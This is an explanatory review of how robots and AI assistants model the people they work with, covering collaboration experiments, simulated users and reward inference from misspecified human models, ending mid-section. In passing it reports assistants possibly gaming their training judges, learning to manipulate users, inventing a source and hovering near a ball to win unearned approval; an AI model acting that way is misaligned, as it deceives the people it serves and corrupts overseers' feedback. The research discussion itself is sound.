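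In an experiment with 60 people, teams earned 52% more with the partial-adaptation robot when an experimenter told the robot after each round whether the person had learned, and 42% more when the robot had to infer this (p < 0.001 for the two settings together). The gain came mainly from the far bottle. In the setting where the robot had to infer learning, six of the ten people whose robot assumed complete adaptation did not empty that bottle in the second round, because they had only seen the robot knock over the bin.

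The new model's forecasts were close but not exact. By the second round, 73% of people in that setting had learned to empty the bottle, compared with the assumed 90%, and by the third round all of them had. The experimenter helped them by reading out the robot's error message when it failed and briefly explaining how torque depends on distance and force. Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited participants on a university campus and note that other groups may learn at a different rate.

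The comparison supports partial adaptation over one rather optimistic alternative. It did not include the BAM robot from the table-carrying study or a robot that assumed people never adapt. In simulations, the advantage of assuming partial adaptation shrank as the number of rounds grew, because people eventually learned the whole table under either plan.

### What two or three rounds can test

In the three experiments where a robot disagreed only through its actions, 57%, 56% and 60% of people switched to its approach. This is reasonable evidence that many people will follow a robot in a short task when little is at stake. However, the three results come from overlapping teams, and two of them use the same table.

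The participants' preferences were probably weak. In the table task, the researchers encouraged people to choose the worse direction by telling them the table was already turned slightly that way. A person with a long-standing habit, or a good reason the robot didn't know about, might be far less willing to switch.

These experiments also provide little evidence about how stable α is, because each participant did the task only two or three times. BAM treats α as fixed for each person throughout a task, but some people changed their minds even over those few trials. In the shared-autonomy experiment, 12 of the 16 people with the adaptive robot went to its preferred bottle in at least one trial, but only nine did so in the last trial, so three had gone back to their first choice. Nobody came back for a second session, so the studies can't show whether more or fewer people would have followed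 the robot a week later.

Over many sessions, people would also see whether following the robot had led to good results. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge in the verbal communication paper that repeated tasks need a model of how people learn from outcomes. In the original BAM paper, they expect adaptation to be much more complex when people recall a long history or reason about each other's beliefs, as in poker.

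### People who are still learning what they like

All the models so far assume that people know what they want, even if they are wrong about how to get it. Someone trying out ways to arrange a new desk doesn't yet know which they will like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan and colleagues study how a robot can help such a person.

In each round, the person suggests one of several options. The robot sees the suggestion and chooses an option, which may be different, and only the person sees the reward. If the person already knew their preferences and suggested the best option more often than any other, the robot could pick whatever they had suggested most often. On average, it would lose only a finite amount of reward, however long the game lasted.

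The same rule can fail badly when the person is learning. Suppose a familiar desk layout satisfies them 40% of the time and a new one would satisfy them 80% of the time. They start out thinking every success rate equally likely for the new layout, so they expect it to satisfy them half the time. If they try it once and dislike it, their estimate falls to one third, and they ask for the familiar layout from then on. A robot that always does what they ask will never give them a chance to find out that the new layout is better. This happens to at least one in five such people.

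A better robot occasionally tries each option regardless of what the person suggests, which gives the person experience they would not have sought themselves. It does this less and less often. Chan and colleagues proved that the share of rounds such a robot spends on inferior options falls to zero, provided the person most often suggests the option that has worked best so far.

Chan and colleagues show that people who learn well by themselves don't always do best with a robot's help. One example is a person who follows win-stay-lose-shift, repeating the last option if it was good and otherwise switching to another at random. Alone, this person never settles on the best option, because they leave it after every bad result. But when the person suggests options to a robot that makes the choice, and each reward is either good or bad, the robot can infer the last reward from the person's next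 suggestion. They suggest the same option again if it was good and a different one if it was bad. The robot can then choose as well as if it had seen the rewards itself.

A more careful learner considers all their past results, so one bad result may not change their next suggestion, and the robot may not find out about it. A person who is better at finding good options alone can therefore give the robot less information. Unlike a pedagogic human, the win-stay-lose-shift person need not intend to teach the robot.

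Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds with four options. The table shows how much reward the robot's help added, compared with the person choosing alone.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes they already know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Usually picks the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
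| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Near-optimal learner (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A person who uses Thompson sampling would eventually settle on the best option alone, but gained far less from help than the person who uses win-stay-lose-shift. The near-optimal learner had a small loss with help because the robot's training method was only approximate; a robot that copied this person's suggestions would have lost nothing. Across a dozen learning strategies, pairs did better when the person's first few choices revealed more about the best option (the correlation between this information and lost reward was −0.82).

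In a variant where the robot could either act or let the person choose, it learned to try the options for the person, then watch what they chose, and finally keep to the option that seemed best. A robot trained to help someone who already knew their preferences skipped the first step.

There were no human participants, and real people may follow none of these strategies. The options also never changed, whatever was chosen. The win-stay-lose-shift example still refutes the general claim that better learners are easier to help.

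### People whose picture of the task changes

A person who knows exactly what they want may still be wrong about how things work. Someone who steers a heavy robot arm for the first time tends to expect it to stop when they release the joystick. It drifts on, and they start to allow for its inertia. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, call what the person believes about the robot, the world or the task their internal model, and let it change at every step:

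wₜ₊₁ = f(w₀, x₀ … xₜ₊₁, u₀ … uₜ)

Here w is the internal model, x is the state of the world, u is the person's action, and f is the function that describes how the person learns. In BAM, the person would keep to one mode or switch to another, whereas in this model they can gradually improve at something the robot never demonstrates.

Tian and colleagues fit the learning rule f to recordings of people who are still learning, for example during their first attempts to steer a new robot. They do not assume that f is Bayes' rule, since people can overestimate, underestimate or miss part of what they see. The recordings contain only states and actions, so the method assumes that each action was roughly the best one given what the person believed at the time. It then searches for the f and the starting beliefs w₀ that make the recorded actions most likely.

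Solving this exactly is intractable because the person's policy changes whenever w does, so the method would have to recompute it at every step. Tian and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the physics as linear and the person's reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the policy. These assumptions limit the method to fairly simple internal models. The learned f is also specific to one kind of task.

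A robot can then plan with w as part of the state and f as part of the rule for how the state changes. Tian and colleagues tested their method in an in-person study where participants steered a robot arm with seven joints, and found that it could help teach people to steer better. They still describe influencing human learning as an open problem.

As a simplification, the modelled person plans as if the robot were contributing nothing, and attributes whatever happens to their own actions and the physics of the arm. If the robot is correcting their steering, such a person could come to believe that the arm is easier to control than it is, and steer badly once the help stops. A person who realises that the robot is helping would learn something different from the same movements, and predicting that would require a model of what people believe about the robot as well as about the arm.

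## Building the human model from rationality assumptions, recorded behaviour or language models

The designer of a human model has to decide how much to assume and how much to learn from data. At one extreme, the designer writes down a reward for each goal and derives the person's actions from it, for instance with the Boltzmann formula. This takes little data and gives predictions even for situations nobody has recorded. At the other extreme, a neural network learns from recordings what people do in each situation. It can pick up habits and mistakes that no theory predicted, but it may be badly wrong in situations with few recordings. Tian and colleagues combined the two approaches by assuming that people act roughly rationally on their beliefs and learning from recordings how those beliefs change.

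A model that predicts actions for each hidden goal also needs recordings in which the goal was known, because goals and biases can't be separated from behaviour alone. Experimenters usually assign the goals themselves.

### Merging in front of a simulated driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on a simulated three-lane road. The robot car drives in the middle lane, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A human driver follows in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it moves left in front of the human, who will then make room. If it waits for the human to pass, it loses time.

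The human driver was also simulated. Its model chose a path by weighing progress against penalties for getting close to other cars, straying from its lane, leaving the road, and steering or accelerating harshly. The model also took the robot's plan for the next few steps as input.

One robot used what psychologists call a theory of mind, a set of assumptions about how someone else makes decisions. It assumed that the driver weighed exactly these costs and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights. Another robot treated the driver as a black box, using a neural network to predict the driver's path from both cars' recent movements and the robot's own plan. Tang and colleagues warn against giving a predictor the robot's whole plan, but this driver did know the plan. Both robots began with data from a driver alone on the road.

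The theory-of-mind robot merged in front of the driver almost from the start. Its model assumed that the driver wanted to avoid collisions, which implied that the driver would react to a car moving in. The black-box robot had no data showing a driver reacting to anything, so it predicted no reaction and waited. Giving it more recordings of milder interactions didn't help. Letting it collect its own data didn't help either, because it never tried the merge and so never recorded a driver making room. The robot at the two doors was stuck for the same reason when it assumed that the person would always choose A.

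The black-box robot caught up only when Swamy and colleagues gave it recordings of the best possible robot interacting with the driver, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. A third robot, which learned by trial and error without a human model, needed several orders of magnitude more data and never came close.

This comparison favours the theory-of-mind robot, because the simulated driver behaved exactly as the theory assumed. Swamy and colleagues therefore altered the driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, one planned only one step ahead, one swerved as soon as the robot turned slightly towards its lane, and one tried aggressively to stay in front. The theory-of-mind robot still learned faster. The black-box robot eventually performed as well in most cases, but never better.

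With the aggressive driver, the theory-of-mind robot did better because of a wrong prediction, which cancelled out a weakness in its planner. The robot expected the driver to slow down, so it merged in front. Merging was a mistake over the few steps the planner looked ahead, but it helped over the whole drive. Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box models would usually outperform theory-of-mind models, given enough data of the right kind. They also abandoned an earlier version of the task, in which the robot came up behind a driver to make them move over, because almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan. A robot's score is therefore an unreliable guide to how well its human model predicts people.

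### Cloned cooks in Overcooked

*Overcooked* is a video game in which players cook together in a cramped kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified two-player version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The goal is not hidden, so the game tests only the human model's second function, predicting what the person will do next.

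At the time, the most successful game-playing systems learned through self-play, practising against copies of themselves. This is fairly safe in competitive games against humans, because an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier. In a cooperative game, however, a partner's unexpected move can ruin the plan. In a small example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent that expects a perfect partner goes for a reward of 8 but gets 1, the worst possible outcome, when the partner makes the wrong choice.

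Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and used behaviour cloning to build human models. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict a person's action from a description of the situation. The description covered only the current state, so the clone was a state-only human. It sometimes kept walking into its partner, and they had to add a rule that made it move at random whenever it got stuck.

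For each kitchen, they trained one clone on half of the recordings and another on the other half. They then trained an agent to cook with the first clone as a fixed part of its environment, and used the second clone to stand in for a new person in the tests. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the second clone, and the agent trained with the first clone did much better with the second than they did.

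The result also held with people, though less strongly. Each of 60 participants recruited online played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a clone scored significantly higher than agents trained through self-play (p = 0.01) or with a population of other agents (p < 0.01). It scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two, where the clone was a poor model of people.

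Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap narrowed because people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play agents kept to a particular route to the serving hatch even when somebody was in the way. The clone kept blocking them, but people learned to step aside, which helped these rigid agents most. The agent trained with a clone couldn't learn to exploit human adaptation because its training partner never adapted.

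The clone also behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so its training partner meets a wider range of situations. That alone may make the partner more robust and explain the clone's success. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, since training with a varied population didn't have the same benefit, but they don't rule it out. Later work gives the idea some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, an agent built to cope with many different ways of playing. With 25 human partners in one kitchen, it scored higher than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). The study used human participants because people adapt to their partners in ways that are hard to simulate.

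An agent's practice partners need to differ in what they want as well as how they play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An agent that had practised only with partners who wanted to make onion soup added onions to the cook's pot of tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

### AssistanceZero's four predictions

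In the Minecraft game, the assistant has to infer the blueprint as well as predict the builder. There are too many possible houses for it to keep a list of goals and update each one by Bayes' rule. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network with a memory. The network reads everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each action that the assistant might take next
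- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- for every cell of the site, the probability of each block type in the finished house
- the probability of each action that the person might take next

The network's third output predicts the blueprint from the history, replacing a calculation with Bayes' rule. It learns to do this during training, when the assistant plays with a simulated builder and the simulation program has access to the blueprint. Its predictions therefore approach the correct probabilities for a builder who behaves like the simulated one, but a real builder with other habits would give the network misleading evidence. Separate probabilities for each cell are enough to score a single move, because the reward for placing a block depends only on the cell where it goes.

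The other outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible futures and spends most of its time on the promising ones. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, works in the same way, but it knows the rules that determine what happens next. The Minecraft assistant has to guess both the person's moves and the reward. Each simulated future takes four steps:

1. The search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of earlier tries, π is the network's first output, N(h) is the number of tries made from this point, and N(h, a) is how many of them used a. The second term favours actions that look good to the network but have had few tries.
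2. It draws a human action from the fourth output and works out where the blocks would then be.
3. It scores the step using the predicted blueprint.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before, takes the network's estimate of the remaining reward, and uses the total to update Q for every action along the way.

After 100 such futures, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often. The network then learns to imitate the search, and the cycle repeats with better guesses. In tests after training, the assistant built about as much of the house without searching before each move as it did with searching. An assistant trained without memory built nothing useful.

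### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders to find one to train with. Two were based on rationality assumptions and learned to build houses alone by reinforcement learning. One of these used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational, and the other used AlphaZero. Three more were clones, trained to imitate five people who built houses in 18 recorded sessions. The people worked alone in half of the sessions and had help in the other half from an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint. One clone learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both. The last three builders used piKL, which combines a clone with search.

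The researchers used cross-entropy to measure how well each model predicted people's actions. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower values are better. The table compares the two reward-based models with the clone and the piKL model that used all the recordings. The last three columns show how much of a house each model built alone.

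| Builder | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with an assistant | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | | 42% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the person's actual move, which is good when there are more than 20,000 possible actions. A value of 12.23 corresponds to about 1 in 200,000. Assigning equal probability to 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the PPO model did worse than uniform guessing. It assigned high probability to efficient moves that people often didn't make.

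This is a poor result for one Boltzmann-like model, but it isn't enough to reject the formula, because the amount of randomness in the PPO model was a training setting rather than a value fitted to the recordings. If β had been fitted to the recordings, the best fit could not have done worse than guessing, since β = 0 is equivalent to guessing.

The clone, by contrast, predicts single moves well but builds too slowly, finishing 71% of a house in the time people take to finish 95%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. One odd move leads to a situation that wasn't in the recordings, where the clone's next move is likely to be even odder.

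piKL corrects this by letting the clone look ahead. It runs a tree search for the moves that earn the most reward, with the clone's probabilities in place of the network's first output. The search approximately maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the clone. With one common form of this penalty, the exact solution would be

πᴴ(a) ∝ π_clone(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the clone considered every action equally likely, this would be the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. If λ is very large, the result is the clone itself. The designer can therefore move gradually between the two approaches. In the search, the constant c has a similar role to λ. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values. At 10, the model built faster than people in the first few minutes and predicted them less well, and at 50 it predicted them better but built too slowly. They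 chose 30, which came closest to people's speed.

The researchers then trained one assistant with each of the eight builders and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL builders helped most overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero builders helped least. All the partners were simulated, and three of the eight were piKL models. The evidence for choosing piKL is therefore how closely it matched people's speed, together with these simulations. The researchers didn't have people work with the assistants trained with the other builders.

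### What memory and an assistant's presence changed

The theory behind the Minecraft assistant models the human as acting only on the current state, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that a behaviour-cloned model with memory predicted people better. They therefore trained the assistant with a simulated builder whose actions also depended on the history. The method allows this because an assistance POMDP permits any fixed human policy.

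| What the clone learned from | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| Assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| All sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| All sessions, no memory | 2.13 | 2.12 |
| All sessions, person's previous action left out | 2.40 | 2.36 |

The version without a memory still isn't strictly state-only, because it received the person's previous action and a record of who had last changed each cell, which the formal state leaves out. Removing the previous action did even more harm than removing the memory. A purely state-only clone, with neither, would probably have done worse still.

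Memory probably improved predictions mostly by capturing the builder's own habits, rather than how people adapt to the assistant. Someone who has just placed three blocks in a row, for example, is likely to place a fourth. Memory improved predictions by 0.24 when people built alone and by only 0.13 when they had help. If its main use were to track people's responses to an assistant, it should have helped more when there was one. Laidlaw and colleagues add that a model with memory can estimate a player's skill and adjust its predictions.

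Surprisingly, a behaviour clone trained on people working alone predicted the actions of people with an assistant almost as well as one trained on assisted sessions. The clone trained on solo sessions scored 2.15, compared with 2.06 for the one trained on assisted sessions, where lower is better. Training on both kinds of session improved the score to 1.99.

People may build in much the same way whether or not they have help, or nine sessions may be too few to show how they change. The same experienced player helped in every assisted session, and a sensible human partner may give people less to adapt to than an AI system that builds walls too high. The results show that, in this game, a useful model doesn't need much data on adaptation, but they are weak evidence that people don't adapt.

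Leaving adaptation out may make the piKL model less accurate for people working with an assistant, which is the situation it was built for. Adding search to the clone raised its cross-entropy by 0.21 for these people, compared with 0.09 for people building alone. The difference may arise because the search plans as if the other player will do nothing, which is false when an assistant is helping.

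### Sixteen people and three assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero, the assistant trained with piKL, with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert and with an assistant trained by imitation. The participants didn't know which assistant they had.

The imitation assistant learned in two stages modelled on the training of language models. Without seeing the blueprints, it first learned to predict the moves the clone made while building 10,000 houses. It then learned to copy the expert helper through fine-tuning on the recorded sessions. It had no human model to plan with and did what a builder or helper would probably do next.

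| Assistant | Average helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They were impressed by how well it learned from corrections.

This is good evidence that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated builder can help real ones, even though the simulation is based on recordings of just five people. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because the fine-tuning stage had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while the language models that inspired it learn from far more examples. The study also cannot show how the human model affected the result, since it used only one of the eight human models.

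### Language models as simulated users

Most tasks are harder to record than block building, and people who want help with an essay could say almost anything, so many researchers use a language model to simulate the person. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how this would turn an ordinary chat into an assistance game. Each message is an action, and the state is the conversation so far. The hidden goal θ is a written description of a task. One language model is given the description and simulates the user, while the assistant sees only the messages. Another language model uses the description to judge whether the assistant has completed the task.

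The simulated user is a policy πᴴ(u | h, θ), where u is the next message and h is the conversation. The state already contains the whole conversation, so a state-only human model is equivalent to a history-conditioned one, and the simulated user can respond to anything the assistant has said.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) puts the goal in the simulated user's instructions. The goals come from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model read each finished conversation and summarised what the user had wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. Another model then played a human user with that goal, under instructions not to give too much detail. Because a model inferred these goals from the conversations, they are guesses, unlike the blueprints in Minecraft.

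Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used a simulated user to train an assistant to look beyond its next reply. Standard training rewards a reply that looks good immediately, which favours a complete answer over a question even when the request is vague. CollabLLM judges each reply m by what it leads to:

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R*(h, m, later messages | g) ]

Here g is the hidden goal and R* is the score for the whole conversation. To estimate the average, a program lets the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns and scores the result. The score rises with task success and with another language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and falls when replies are long. The assistant then learns to prefer the replies with the highest averages. Looking two turns ahead balanced quality and computation well.

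In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumes the user also wants to convert everything to lower case and remove common words, and its final program is wrong. CollabLLM asks about such choices first and writes a correct program.

Wu and colleagues report that, in simulation, CollabLLM improved on the best alternative by an average of 18.5% across writing, coding and maths tasks. The absolute gains were modest, with maths accuracy rising from 12.5% to 16.5%. They also had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

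It also sometimes asked unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### Where simulated users differ from real ones

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) reports that current language models playing users lose track of their goals over several turns, and proposes to correct this by recording their progress towards each part of the goal. This problem can be particularly harmful in an assistance game, because the judge continues to score the assistant against the original θ while the simulated user asks for something else. The assistant then gets a low score for doing what the user said, and over many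 conversations it would learn that users' messages are poor evidence of what they want.

Simulated users are also too cooperative. Suh and colleagues describe simulated users' messages as clear, well organised and predictable, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. To find out how much this matters, they trained several copies of one small language model, each with a different simulated user but otherwise in the same way. The basic simulator was a language model told to play a person. A second version started each conversation with a real user's opening message, and a third was given personalities, such as an impatient user who wants short answers. The last was a behaviour clone for conversation, made by fine-tuning the same language model on real users' messages from WildChat.

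The researchers then tested the assistants on 1,024 difficult conversations kept out of training, scoring the answers against a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The original model satisfied 51.1% of the items. Training with the basic simulator raised this to 53.6%, with real opening messages to 56.6%, with personalities to 57.7% and with the clone to 61.5%. The clone's advantage over the basic simulator was largest in creative writing. The difference was not significant in maths and coding, perhaps because success there depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

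In the study that followed, 283 people worked on pieces of writing and chose between two assistants' replies at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the basic simulator to the original model 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the clone to the original model 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the basic simulator 57.3% of the time.

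Wu and colleagues also instructed a language model to play a person, and people liked the resulting assistant. The two results are compatible, because CollabLLM's gains may come more from other design choices than from a realistic simulated user. Its score rewarded engagement and brevity as well as success, and its simulated user was instructed to copy the style of earlier messages. Suh and colleagues kept the scoring and training method the same, so their study is better evidence about the simulator itself.

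Assistants paired with simulated users that weren't in their training showed the same weakness that Carroll and colleagues had found in self-play. The table gives average scores out of 100 from language-model judges.

| Simulated user in the test | Original model | Assistant trained with the basic simulator | Assistant trained with the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
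| Clone | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second clone, from other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A test with the basic simulator alone would have shown no real difference between the two trained assistants. The clones did show a difference, and they ranked the assistants in the same order as real people did. But even the clones overstated the improvement from training. With them, the assistant trained with the basic simulator scored 12 points more than the original model, while real people noticed no improvement. The judges in this test had also scored the assistants during training, so the assistants may partly have learned to get high scores from those judges.

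A more capable language model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user. Suh and colleagues replaced the model that simulated a person with newer ones of up to 32 billion parameters and found no significant improvement in the assistants, although making the clone larger did help. They suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user. The result may not extend to the much larger models now available.

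### Do simulated users adapt as people do?

Within a conversation, a simulated user can react to whatever the assistant has done, but the way it was built gives some reason to doubt that it reacts like a person. A cooperative simulator may answer a fifth question as readily as the first, while complaints about repeated questions in the CollabLLM study show that people lose patience. Only the length penalty and the engagement rating discourage an assistant trained with such a simulator from asking questions, and it won't learn when a real user would lose patience.

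The clone should be better in this respect, since its training conversations include people who were annoyed, confused or unwilling to explain. In Suh and colleagues' tests, assistants' scores fell from turn to turn in conversations with the clone, and fell faster for an assistant trained with a simulator that used real opening messages but invented the rest. In conversations with that simulator, scores stayed about the same. The difficulty came from how users continued, so realistic first messages were not enough.

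However, the clone learned how people responded to the versions of ChatGPT in use between April 2023 and May 2024. As training changes the new assistant, it starts to write messages unlike any in those recordings, and the clone has to extrapolate how people would respond. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator has to stay realistic while the assistant changes, and suggest either keeping simulated conversations short and starting them from the middle of real ones, or retraining the simulator as new conversations come in. Carroll and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for Overcooked in 2019: periodically recording people with the current agent and updating the clone.

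New recordings also help when an assistant learns to manipulate users from their feedback, because a simulator trained on old conversations may not reproduce how people respond once they notice the manipulation.

This training leaves out adaptation from one conversation to the next. Suh and colleagues limit simulated conversations to five turns, and each begins with a user who has never met the assistant. A real person may check every claim after catching the assistant inventing a source, or stop checking after finding it reliable. In the two-door game, the right plan for ten short sessions depended on whether the person remembered the earlier ones. Training only with new users gives an assistant no incentive to earn trust that would help in later conversations.

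The preference study can't show whether the clone adapts as people do, because it measures the finished assistants and not the simulated users' reactions. A more direct test would give people and simulated users the same opening exchanges, half of which include a serious mistake by the assistant, and compare how often each group questions the assistant's next answer.

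## How a wrong human model leads to the wrong goal

When a robot infers a person's goal by Bayes' rule, its human model determines which goal each action is evidence for and how strong that evidence is. If the model is wrong, the robot can assign a higher probability to the wrong goal the longer it watches the person.

### A habit read as a preference

Suppose a robot is inferring whether a person prefers tea or coffee. The person prefers coffee, but the tea is at the front of the cupboard, and out of habit they make tea on 60% of mornings. The robot uses the Boltzmann model with the same numbers as before, so it assigns tea a probability of 0.73 if the person prefers tea and 0.27 if they prefer coffee. A second robot, whose model includes the habit, assigns tea a probability of 0.9 if the person prefers tea and 0.6 if they prefer coffee. Both robots start with a probability of 0.5 that the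 person prefers tea.

| What the robots see | Belief in "prefers tea", Boltzmann model | Belief in "prefers tea", model with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 teas, 2 coffees | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 6 teas, 4 coffees | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 12 teas, 8 coffees | 0.98 | 0.002 |

The Boltzmann robot goes wrong because 60% is closer to a prediction of 73% than to one of 27%. Bayes' rule only compares the goals on the robot's list with one another. With enough data, the belief settles on whichever goal gives the person's actions the highest average log-probability, even if every goal predicts them badly. Fitting the rationality parameter β to the data would only slow the mistake. With the best fit, about 0.4, the belief in tea would still be 0.83 after 20 mornings.

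In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan recommends that AI systems stay uncertain about the reward function, because this protects them from accidental correlations in the feedback. It doesn't protect them from systematically biased feedback. For example, the tea robot kept a probability for each goal throughout, but the habit still misled it.

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person on a grid who heads for a reward at the bottom because they don't look far enough ahead to see the one at the top. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. In simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired goal inference far more than differences between types of irrationality did. Some irrationalities even made the goal easier to infer, as long as the robot's human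 model included them.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot cannot learn both the habit and the preference just by watching a person, unless it makes further assumptions. Their planner p is the rule that turns a person's reward function R into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

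For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help it identify the reward function. They also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the reward a robot loses by not following the best policy. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

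The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations do very well:

- The person wants nothing and would act this way whatever they wanted.
- At every moment, the person wants to do exactly what they are doing, and chooses it perfectly.
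- The person hates everything they do, and always chooses the worst option.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of π and a few extra lines of code. Any other explanation also produces π when run, so it can't be much shorter.

The opposite of the person's goal also explains their behaviour equally well if the planner is reversed too. If planner p with goal R explains a policy, so does planner −p with goal −R, where −p does with any goal what p does with its negative. The two minus signs make the program only slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants coffee and plans sensibly from someone who wants to avoid coffee and plans backwards.

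The simplicity results assume a programming language that can express these few operations briefly, but someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the right explanation were among the simplest, the absurd ones and its own opposite would be about as simple.

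### Adding assumptions or evidence

The result applies to a robot that assumes nothing except simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions, which they call normative, about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The Boltzmann formula is another such assumption. People must share some assumptions of this kind, since they constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree.

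Recordings of people pursuing assigned goals give designers separate evidence about biases. To use that evidence, designers still have to assume that people plan the same way for other goals, which they can't prove from the recordings.

Evidence about how somebody reached a decision can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call fits both explanations, but her reasoning would distinguish them. An observer would still have to know which of Alice's thoughts represented her chance of winning.

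Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose using what people believed they saw to interpret their feedback. They cite an early experiment in which people gave feedback on videos of a simulated robot hand. Some approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that modelled this belief could treat the approval as support for grasping the ball rather than hovering near it.

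In their model, a person's feedback on an observation o is

feedback(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

The sum runs over features ω, such as "the ball is grasped". R(ω) is how much the person values the feature, and ε(o, ω) is how strongly they believe it is present. If people always think that a hand near the ball is also grasping it, their feedback reveals only the sum of the two features' values. A single video in which they can see that the hand is near the ball but not grasping it would let the system separate the two values. In their theoretical work, Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if the person's beliefs across all observations span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that can occur. The system has to know the features and the beliefs, which they consider unrealistic. They therefore show that a more flexible model can replace the exact one under certain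 conditions, and suggest building it from a large pretrained model.

### How close the model has to be

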